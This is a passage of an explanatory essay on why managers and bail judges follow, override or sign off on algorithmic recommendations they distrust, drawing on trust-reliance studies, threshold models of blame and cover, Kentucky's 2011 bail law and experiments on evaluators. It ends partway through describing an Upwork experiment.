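# Why managers follow, override or approve AI recommendations they distrust

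## Trust in a recommendation and acting on it

Many organisations now give their staff software that recommends decisions, such as how many cleaners to put on a shift, which applicant to interview, or when a patient should leave hospital. In most of these arrangements a person still decides whether to follow the recommendation. People at work sometimes follow one they think is wrong, or reject one they think is right, because they answer to owners, superiors and colleagues, and the other choice would have worse consequences for them. Researchers, however, have mostly explained the decision by trust, plausibly assuming that people follow advice they believe and ignore advice they doubt.

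Suppose a hotel's scheduling software recommends five housekeepers for a Saturday. The manager knows a wedding party will check out late and thinks the hotel needs seven. But the owner wants to lower the wage bill and has already asked why the hotel keeps bringing in more people than the software recommends, so the manager brings in five.

The manager might instead privately agree that five people are enough but bring in seven anyway, because a manager who only ever confirms the software's number may soon have no say over the roster. Or the manager might think five is too few but sign off on it, because a regional director has staked their reputation on the software and objecting would mean a fight with the director.

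The manager is invented, but the setting is ordinary enough. The hotel consultant Terence Ronson, whose argument *Hospitality Leaders Warned They're Asking the Wrong AI Questions* (2026) summarises, complains that owners and asset managers spend their AI reviews on security certificates and privacy paperwork. In his view they rarely ask whether software is directing housekeeping schedules or changing room rates, or who answers for the errors. (That is one consultant's opinion, not a count of hotels.)

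### Belief and behaviour

Trust is a person's belief that a system's recommendation is good enough to justify the risk of acting on it. Distrust is a belief that the recommendation is probably wrong, or too unreliable to act on. Reliance means acting on a recommendation, whatever the person believes about it. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Approval is a formal sign-off, which may involve no independent judgement.

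The "risk" in the definition of trust is the risk that the recommendation turns out badly, leaving beds unmade and guests waiting in the lobby, not the risk of annoying the owner. If it included the owner's annoyance, a manager who followed a bad recommendation out of fear would count as trusting it, and there would be no distrust to explain.

Belief and behaviour can combine in four ways:

| | Follows the recommendation | Overrides it |
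|---|---|---|
| **Trusts it** | The manager thinks five housekeepers is right and brings in five. | The manager thinks five is right but brings in seven, to keep control of the roster. |
| **Distrusts it** | The manager thinks five is too few but brings in five, because the owner wants savings. | The manager thinks five is too few and brings in seven. |

An outsider who sees only the rosters can tell whether a manager followed a recommendation, but not whether the manager trusted it. The adherence rate, which many studies use as their main measure, has the same limitation. It is the share of recommendations that staff carry out unchanged, so a manager who follows every roster has a rate of 100% whether they believe in all of them or none.

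The table simplifies, because belief comes in degrees and a manager who signs forty rosters in a morning may hold no belief about most of them. Still, researchers repeatedly describe people relying on systems they don't trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that a person might not trust a system highly and yet have to rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI answers despite having little trust in them, even though no owner was pressing them to save money. The paper attributes this to the social side of dealing with an AI system, which drew students in although they rated the system poorly as a source of knowledge.

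### From belief to behaviour: the usual account

The standard starting point is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), in which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions when one cannot fully monitor or control that party. They distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which consists of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or not, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

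In this account, a person watches a system perform and forms an impression of how good it is. That impression affects how much they trust the system, which in turn affects how much they rely on it. They then see how things turn out and update their impression. Lee and See added that trust "guides, but does not determine" reliance, but later work tends to omit this qualification. *How Can I Trust You?*, on drivers of partly automated cars, describes reliance simply as the behaviour that results from trust. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, observe that research on decision support has mainly examined how users come to trust algorithms and how that trust affects reliance.

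The literature has three terms for relying too little or too much on algorithms. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues made the idea well known in 2015 with evidence that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation, described by Logg and colleagues in 2019, is the tendency to follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. This need not be an error, since the algorithm is often more accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats it as an error when people defer to an algorithm despite their own better knowledge of the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which can happen even when people have no preference for machines.

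All three describe patterns of behaviour without identifying a cause, although people often use them as if they did. In the data, a manager who overrides good advice to protect a job looks exactly like a case of algorithm aversion, and one who signs off on a bad roster to avoid a quarrel looks like a case of automation bias. Even within the aversion literature, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* describes people who reject algorithmic advice while knowing that the algorithm is more accurate and that rejecting it will cost them money. The pattern can also reverse for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites a study by Bogard and Shu in which aversion reversed once the social norm favoured using algorithms.

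### How well trust predicts reliance

If trust mostly determined reliance, people who report more trust on a questionnaire would follow more recommendations. Researchers usually measure this relationship with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect positive relationship). Squaring r gives the share of the variation in reliance that reported trust accounts for.

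Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed published studies that measured both trust, by questionnaire, and dependence, the ergonomists' term for following a system's advice or switching it on. The average correlation was about .15, so trust accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in behaviour. The 25 correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and eight were negative. The highest came from an experiment with six participants. Patton and Wickens (2024), in the journal review *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In the experiments they reviewed that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

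Trust was more clearly related to how much people checked the system than to how often they followed its advice. Across a handful of eye-tracking studies, Patton found a correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, meaning that people who trusted the system more tended to look at it less. So a distrustful operator may follow the advice about as often as a trusting one but spend more time watching the system.

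Much of this evidence is old, and much of it concerns alarms and control panels rather than AI advice. Newer experiments tend to find a somewhat stronger link, though still a modest one:

- *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested a questionnaire about trust in AI health advice. Among 146 participants whose first answer differed from the AI system's, trust correlated with moving towards its advice at .35, or about 12% of the variation. An older, widely used automation questionnaire managed .24, and a measure of people's general propensity to trust managed .07.
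- In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance. More trust went with accepting more correct advice, and also with less willingness to stand by a correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong.
- *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI system. Only trust in its competence predicted reliance (a standardised effect of .209). What participants had thought before the conversation predicted their decision more than twice as strongly.
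- *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found no correlation at all between a ten-question trust score and adherence. Its adherence score was really a measure of how much a person's accuracy improved with the system, though, which is not quite the same as how often the person followed it.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that some studies find a strong relationship between trust and reliance, while others find so little that one team coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". What a study counts as reliance also matters. A meta-analysis by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Key Influencing Factors on User Trust and Its Effects*, found that trust in AI assistants predicts the intention to use them, though results vary between studies. But intention, like trust, is self-reported on a questionnaire, and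 a person can intend to use a tool and then ignore what it recommends.

### Why a weak correlation does not point to incentives

Trust correlated only weakly with acting on a recommendation in these experiments, even though the participants were mostly volunteers at a screen, with no owner to please and no promotion at stake. The weak correlation is therefore not evidence that pressure from above explains whatever trust does not. Whatever weakened it in the experiments probably also affects hotel managers.

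Some of the weakness is a measurement artefact. Noisy measures shrink a correlation by a known amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If the true correlation between trust and behaviour is .50, the questionnaire has a reliability of .8, and the behaviour, which might be a handful of decisions, has a reliability of .4, the observed correlation will be about .28. Asking about the wrong kind of trust lowers it further. General propensity to trust had a correlation of .07 with behaviour, compared with .35 for trust in the health advice itself. This suggests that a person's general attitude to machines is close to useless for predicting what they will do with one recommendation.

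Self-confidence may also help explain why trusting a recommendation doesn't always lead to acting on it. Patton found that people's use of automation depended on the difference between their trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability. For example, one manager might rate their trust in the software at 60 out of 100 and in their own judgement at 50, while another rates them at 80 and 95. The second manager would trust the software more but rely on it less, and both would be acting sensibly given their ratings.

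Workload can also affect whether people use automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports on 17 US Army aviators who each completed four five-minute simulations, handling four tasks at once with automation available for every task. Neither their general trust in automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted whether they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high, and more likely to hand over a task unprompted when it needed continuous attention. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, so its workload finding is more useful. A manager dealing with a burst pipe may accept a doubtful roster for the same reason.

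People also respond to a system's quality without reporting any change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people depended on the automation more when it improved and less when it got worse, but their trust ratings did not change. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had players drill for imaginary oil on a map while a program suggested where to drill. How close players clicked to the suggestions tracked the program's accuracy better than their later opinions of the program did.

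Prior agreement also makes a recommendation's influence hard to measure. If the manager had already planned on five housekeepers, we can't tell whether a recommendation of five had any influence. The health-advice study avoided this problem by counting only participants who initially disagreed with the AI system, but many studies count every decision that matches the recommendation.

Pooling groups can also mislead in the other direction. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, reports a correlation of .425 between trust and agreement with the AI system across all participants. Within the three groups it compared, the correlations were −.35, −.35 and −.17, though the last could be due to chance. Such a complete reversal is odd enough to warrant some suspicion. If the figures are right, the positive correlation came from differences between the groups, and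 within a group, people who trusted the AI more tended to agree with it less.

A strong correlation between trust and reliance wouldn't rule out incentives, either. Thomas Sheridan, an early researcher on automation, suggested in 1989 that people come to trust a system more when they depend on it, because they want to trust what they depend on. An owner who pushed managers to use the software could therefore raise their reliance first and their trust afterwards, and the two would correlate even though the owner's pressure had led to both.

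To show that incentives affect the decision, a study would ideally hold the recommendation and the person's belief about it fixed, change only the consequences of disagreeing, and see whether the decision changes. Organisations rarely arrange such a test. The next best evidence comes from a rule change that makes those consequences worse for some decision-makers but not others, an experiment that randomly assigns who is monitored, or documents and testimony in which people recorded their doubts before they signed.

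### Surveys of use and trust

Large surveys seem to show that many people follow AI without trusting it. In the largest recent one, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% intentionally use AI regularly. Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a summary of the same survey, reports that 46% are willing to trust AI systems. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 20% use AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

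Software developers show a wider gap. In the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). Yet 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, while 33% trusted it and 3% trusted it highly.

In the 2026 results, published in October, 65.9% of those who answered the question on use had programming assistants or agents (tools that carry out several steps on their own), according to Libnanews' *Developers*. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* puts the share using no AI tools at 17.2%. Almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions. So a good part of what looked like use without trust may be use with checking, which is reasonable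 for a tool that is fast but makes mistakes.

The figures for the two years do not establish a clear trend. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2026, and that respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on the company's own site, blog or mailing list.

Both surveys have a bigger limitation, which is that people can use AI without acting on its recommendations. A developer who asks for code, reads it and throws it away has used AI without relying on it. People's willingness to use an AI system also depends on the role they give it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisors for various tasks. People declined all three 12% of the time when the task was only to consult one, and 38%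 of the time when the advisor would act on their behalf. A single yes-or-no question about use can't distinguish between these cases. The headline figures also don't show whether a respondent's employer required the tool, what the consequences of refusing it would have been, or what the respondent thought of any particular piece of advice.

### Pressures other than trust

The hotel manager's three decisions depended on what the manager stood to lose by overriding the recommendation or by following it. The cost of disagreement is what a person stands to lose by overriding a recommendation, whether pay, job, standing, time or legal protection. Cover is the protection from blame that a person gains by having followed a recommendation that proves wrong.

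Four pressures come up repeatedly:

- **Cost targets.** A manager with a savings target may accept a lean roster because the target is certain and the unmade beds are only likely.
- **Owner pressure.** Owners and investors make demands, often for savings or revenue, that reach the manager who decides, and the manager may find it easier to follow the software than to explain to them why not.
- **Professional autonomy.** Skilled workers and managers have a recognised right to decide by their own judgement, and some will override good advice to keep it.
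- **Political risk.** Disagreeing with a system that a superior, a minister or a majority of colleagues has backed can damage a person's standing even when the disagreement is correct.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an online experiment in which concern about how they would look led participants to rely less on AI advice and perform worse. Their bonus depended only on accuracy, so they had no financial reason to protect their image.

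These pressures can lead a manager to follow or override the software, depending on what it recommends. A manager with a savings target has a reason to follow software that recommends five housekeepers, but to override it if it recommends nine.

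## Bail judges and the cost of contradicting a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The decision often takes only a few minutes. In many courts the judge has a risk score, which is an estimate, given as a number or label, of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again (together, "misconduct"). Some courts add a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge can follow or override.

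Bail judges have little in common with hotel managers, but researchers can study them in unusual detail because courts record every decision and whether released defendants came back for trial. Researchers can also separate the recommendation from the information behind it. A score is a prediction, and a recommendation reflects a choice, often a legislature's, about what to do with that prediction. When a state adds recommendations to scores that judges already have, the judges learn nothing new about the defendants. If their decisions change, it is probably not because their beliefs about the defendants changed.

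### How a penalty changes the decision

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option after receiving an algorithm's recommendation. Their running example is a judge, for whom detaining the defendant is the safe option and releasing them is the risky one.

The judge can make two mistakes. Detaining someone who would have behaved well has a cost, c_I, and releasing someone who then commits misconduct has another, c_II. If the judge believes the risk of misconduct is p, the expected cost of release is p × c_II and the expected cost of detention is (1 − p) × c_I. Release is therefore the better choice when

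p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

Suppose a judge weighs a bad release three times as heavily as a needless detention. The judge will then release anyone whose risk they put at 25% or less.

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a bad release costs the judge more if the algorithm had recommended detention. They call this added penalty Δ_II, and it lowers the threshold to

c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

With a penalty of 6, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

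A judge might give the recommendation no weight as evidence and believe, from the file, that the risk is 15%. Without the penalty, release has an expected cost of 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 and detention 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the judge releases the defendant. With the penalty, the expected cost of release rises to 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, so the judge follows the recommendation and detains the defendant, despite still thinking the recommendation is wrong.

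The result is wasteful because only the judge bears the penalty. If the judge sees 100 such defendants and is right about the 15%, releasing them all would lead to 15 bad releases and a loss of 45 to everyone else, while detaining them all would lead to 85 needless detentions and a loss of 85. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a bigger penalty never improves decisions from the designer's point of view, as long as the designer and the judge agree on how bad each mistake is. They also show that giving a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none, because the judge stops acting on information about the case that only the judge has.

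Other people could impose the penalty on the judge. McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits, malpractice suits against doctors, and hiring managers who have to explain a poor hire that the screening test had advised against. Albright, an economist whose study of Kentucky comes up below, cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

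The penalty could also come from the judge's own aversion to loss. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, and the recommended option may become the point from which they measure both. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this produces the same behaviour as their penalty, with Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II, where λ is how much more heavily a loss weighs than a gain. If λ = 3 and c_II = 3, the penalty is (3 − 1) × 3 = 6, as in the example. So a judge with no reporters or voters to worry about might still detain at 15% because they dread having ignored a warning.

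Some costs of disagreement don't depend on how the override turns out, such as an argument with a superior or the time spent writing a justification. In a variant of the model with a flat cost d for any departure from a "detain" recommendation, the threshold becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II), and a flat cost of 0.6 also lowers it to 0.10. If the judge is sure the defendant will behave, a penalty for bad outcomes has no effect, but a flat cost greater than 1 still leads the judge to detain. The hotel manager who approves a thin roster to avoid a fight with the regional director faces a flat cost, since the fight would happen even if the manager turned out to be right.

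### Cover

A recommendation can also reduce the penalty a judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases someone on a "release" recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. Suppose this halves the penalty for a bad release, from 3 to 1.5. The threshold for detention rises to 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.40. A judge who puts the risk at 35% would detain the defendant without the recommendation and release them with it.

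This is Albright's theory. In McLaughlin and Spiess's slightly different model, a "release" recommendation adds a penalty, Δ_I, for needlessly detaining someone against the recommendation, but does not change the cost of a bad release. The threshold is then (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I), and a penalty of 1 also gives 0.40.

| Situation | Cost of a needless detention | Cost of a bad release | Highest risk at which the judge releases |
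|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| "Detain", with a penalty for a bad release against it | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| "Release", with cover | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| "Release", with a penalty for a needless detention against it | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |

The last two judges would make the same decisions, one because releasing feels safer and the other because detaining feels more dangerous. The first reason, having cover for a release, seems more likely in a bail court. As McLaughlin and Spiess point out, nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so a judge who detains needlessly may face no scrutiny for it.

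### Withholding some recommendations

If judges are too reluctant to contradict a "detain" recommendation, one remedy is to issue fewer such recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess find that, under fairly mild assumptions, the designer should set the risk threshold for recommending detention somewhat higher than if judges felt no penalty for contradicting the recommendation.

Their other remedy is for the software to give no recommendation when its risk score least clearly favors either choice. In the worked example, the judge who believes the risk is 15% would have no recommendation to contradict, so the threshold would return to 25% and the judge would release the defendant.

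Many courts show judges a score, with or without a recommendation, and a judge may treat a high score as advice to detain. In that case the designer could hide the middling scores. This withholds information from judges, which would be pointless if they felt no penalty for contradicting a score. But middling scores provide little information about which choice is right, and in McLaughlin and Spiess's example, hiding a narrow band of scores around the middle prevents more harm than it causes.

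It is unclear how well the proposal would work in a real court. It depends on judges treating the missing recommendation as neutral, and a nervous judge might take "don't know" as a reason to detain. The case for it also assumes that the judge and the designer agree about c_I and c_II. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if judges start out too afraid of bad releases, a recommendation that puts some pressure on them to follow it could improve their decisions. Kentucky's legislature tried something close to this in 2011.

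### Kentucky's release recommendations

From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky scored defendants with a twelve-question checklist. For example, a defendant got seven points for being charged while another case was pending, and two for lacking a verified local address where they had lived for at least a year. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer then phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the points behind it.

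A new state law, House Bill 463, took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended that defendants at low or moderate risk be released without money bail, which is a sum a defendant must post to leave jail. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could still override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

The legislature asked judges for a big change. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only about a third of cases. The legislature set the cut-off at a score of 14, but would have had to set it at 4 to match what judges were already doing.

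Albright (2025) used the change to test two theories in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. If recommendations only inform judges, the law should have made no difference, because judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations protect judges from some of the consequences of a bad release, lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no change for the rest.

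Across about 131,000 cases, the rate of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. Albright found no sign that the two groups' rates had been diverging before the law, but had less than three months of earlier data to check.

The second comparison was limited to defendants close to the cut-off, since scores of 13 and 14 mean nearly the same risk. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because defendants just above the line more often had a felony conviction. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with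 a score of 14 who received a lenient decision.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To account for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions in marginal cases.

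This figure comes from the latest version of the paper. Earlier drafts gave 40% or 50%, and McKay (2025) uses the 50% figure in *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works. The current version still includes both numbers as estimates before the adjustment.

In a separate check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can see that these people are low risk without a label, so the law is unlikely to have changed what judges believed about them. The rate of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

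The evidence that the recommendations themselves changed decisions is therefore fairly strong, but the reason they did so is an inference. Albright thinks they gave judges cover, and told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature". But court records don't show judges' motives, and other explanations would fit the records about as well. Judges may have taken the law as an authoritative statement of how much risk the public should bear, and followed it out of duty. Or they may have been busy and chosen the option that required no explanation, even if explaining the alternative took only two words. Albright does cite reports of New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Those judges were openly shifting the blame, though in another state and under different rules.

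Albright also describes two studies that point the same way, each with a weakness that the Kentucky study mostly avoids:

- Hausman (2024) found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the recommendations may not deserve all the credit.
- Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) looked at sentencing guidelines and used cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The errors affected the sentences that judges handed down. A judge who didn't notice the error may simply have believed the number, however.

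The Kentucky result is modest. Six points means six more lenient decisions per hundred marginal cases, and release without money bail is not the same as release, since some defendants who face money bail pay it and go home. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on the number of people incarcerated, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. An earlier evaluation of the Kentucky law (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when support from the court bureaucracy waned. If judges followed the tool to protect themselves from blame, that protection may have lasted only as long as they expected someone to back them.

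### Judges before and after an election

A bad release is riskier for a judge when an election is near, but the algorithm is the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races with colleagues who weren't. Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

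The two groups had very similar caseloads. In both groups, the algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and 43% of cases involved a felony charge. It is hard to argue that the candidates had come to trust the algorithm more, since they would have had to lose that trust again within months. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra detentions don't seem to have improved safety much.

Angelova and colleagues studied 38,953 hearings held between November 2016 and July 2019, but these involved only 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. A few cautious judges among those 17 could account for much of the pattern, so its direction is more certain than its size.

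It is also unclear what the candidates feared. It may have been a headline about a judge who ignored a warning, which is the penalty Δ_II, or any headline about a released defendant, with or without a warning. In the worked example, if an election tripled the cost of every bad release from 3 to 9, the threshold would fall to 0.10 even with no recommendation. High-risk defendants would be among the first the judge stopped releasing, so the judge would seem to be following the algorithm more closely. With either fear, the judge's own standing affects the decision, but only the first involves a penalty for contradicting the algorithm.

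The penalty for contradicting the algorithm usually did not deter judges. Over the whole period, they released about two-thirds of the defendants it recommended detaining.

### What judges think of the scores

Some researchers have asked judges what they believe, which court records don't show. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023 and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

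Many of the judges doubted the scores. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Williams, pointed out that some of the information came from the defendants themselves and that the criminal history might be incomplete. Several thought the scores exaggerated the danger from people with old convictions or no job. They used the scores anyway when they were short of time, mainly because of long court lists. Judge Brown liked to know why a defendant had scored high and whether the number made sense, but said that when he was in a hurry he would open the file and go straight to the score.

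Judges also worried about blame. In two of the four counties they had to stand for re-election, and judges in one of those counties had a name for wanting to keep their decisions out of the next day's local paper. Another judge said the worst nightmare was releasing someone on a low bond who then hurt somebody. Esthappan found that judges could shift responsibility to the tool by keeping their decisions in line with the score. Judge Hall admitted to doing this when a victim wanted a defendant locked up and the score favoured release. He would explain that the score and the statute guided the court, knowingly using the score as cover in Albright's sense.

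The judges used the scores selectively, however. When a score was inconvenient, they would say "despite the risk score" and give a reason for departing from it. Esthappan watched one judge, Judge Garcia, interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score and order the defendant's detention because the case involved an extended ammunition magazine. According to Esthappan, judges take a political risk when they release someone with a high score who is then rearrested, but not when they treat someone with a low score harshly. McLaughlin and Spiess suggested the same imbalance on theoretical grounds.

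Esthappan concludes that judges mostly used scores to justify harsh decisions. Judge Hall's example and the Kentucky evidence point toward leniency instead. These findings are compatible if a score's effect depends on what the tool recommends and how much backing it has. In Kentucky, a state law recommended leniency in nine cases out of ten, which gave judges considerable protection from blame for releasing defendants.

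The interview evidence is limited because the judges chose to take part and described their own conduct, which Esthappan did not check systematically against their rulings. They might also remember fearing newspaper coverage more readily than routinely agreeing with the software. Still, when judges admit to using a score to avoid blame, the admission is more believable because it is unflattering.

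Esthappan also cites a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually acted in line with the tool without usually agreeing with its scores. Some of them may have reached the same decision for their own reasons, so the figure does not measure deference.

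### Whether following is simply wiser

Perhaps judges follow recommendations because the algorithm is better at the job than they are. A sensible judge who knew this would defer to it, even without pressure from newspapers or elections.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city made decisions more accurate by overriding algorithmic recommendations. The judges overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

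Judges may override an algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people, which is a difference in values and not a mistake. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. Some of the defendants the algorithm would have released had been detained by the judge, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges had released the kinds of people whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the behavior of those released defendants to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved.

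One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm.

So most judges in that city would have made more accurate decisions if they had followed the recommendation more often. A judge who detains someone out of fear, against their own judgement, may well be making the right decision. Pressure to follow an algorithm therefore doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. The penalty in the worked example did harm because the judge was right about the 15%, whereas most judges in this city would probably have been wrong.

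The less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the more skilled ones, for similar defendants and at similar levels of risk. If judges deferred because the algorithm was better, the less skilled ones should have deferred more. The two groups were also alike in age, politics and experience, though the more skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Apparently, either judges had little idea which group they belonged to, or knowing didn't affect how often they overrode the algorithm.

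Greater accuracy doesn't explain the other findings either. The algorithm's accuracy did not rise before an election and fall after it. In Kentucky, the scores had been available all along, but judges became more lenient only when the legislature attached a recommendation to the scores.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to events. After another defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain people who were plainly low risk, with no detectable change in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a failure to filter out noise. The same behaviour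 could also come from fear of blame, as Albright suggests, since a recent scandal makes the next bad release more damaging for the judge.

None of these studies directly measures the penalty for contradicting an algorithm. Researchers would have to keep the mistake the same, vary only whether the person had gone against a recommendation, and measure how harshly others respond, as in experiments on supervisors who cut bonuses after overrides. If the penalty is real, it falls on skilled and unskilled judges alike. A judge in the top 10% who releases a defendant against a "detain" recommendation may have an excellent reason, such as a place in a treatment programme that isn't in the algorithm's data. If the defendant commits a crime anyway, newspapers will have the score but probably not the judge's record on overrides.

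## Two experiments on what evaluators penalise

Two experiments in which one person evaluates another's use of AI advice seem to contradict each other. In a laboratory, managers paid people less for overriding an AI system, whereas workers on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, expected an evaluator to mark them down for following one.

### Lower bonuses after an override

Mirko Kremer, Hossein Nikpayam and Francis de Véricourt, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, ran the laboratory experiment. Decision-makers received a recommendation from a model and either followed it or used their own judgement. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Some managers could see all the recommendations, some only one and some none. According to the ResponseSource press release, managers paid lower bonuses to decision-makers who overrode a recommendation,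 even when the override led to a better result.

Only summaries of the experiment are easy to find. The press release and Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* (2025), which largely repeats it, omit the number of participants, the size of the pay cut and the results for each group of managers. The results by group matter most because managers who couldn't see the recommendation couldn't penalise anyone for departing from it, so their results would show what managers paid for the outcome alone. If these managers also paid less to people who had overridden the model, the override itself wouldn't be the reason.

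If the finding holds, the bonus cut is more like a penalty for disagreeing with the AI regardless of the outcome than like the main penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which applied only when an override turned out badly.

According to the press release, decision-makers followed the model against their own better judgement out of fear. That is plausible, but the summaries include no measure of what the decision-makers believed, and some may have come to trust the model. The press release also presents the result as proof of over-reliance on AI "in many organisations", but one laboratory experiment is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

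### Following AI while an evaluator watches

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people use good advice less when someone with influence over their next job can see them taking it. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork for a half-hour job that paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear", "oven" and "truck". After sorting each image, the worker saw an AI system's recommendation. If it differed from the worker's answer, the worker could only keep the original answer or switch to the AI system's.

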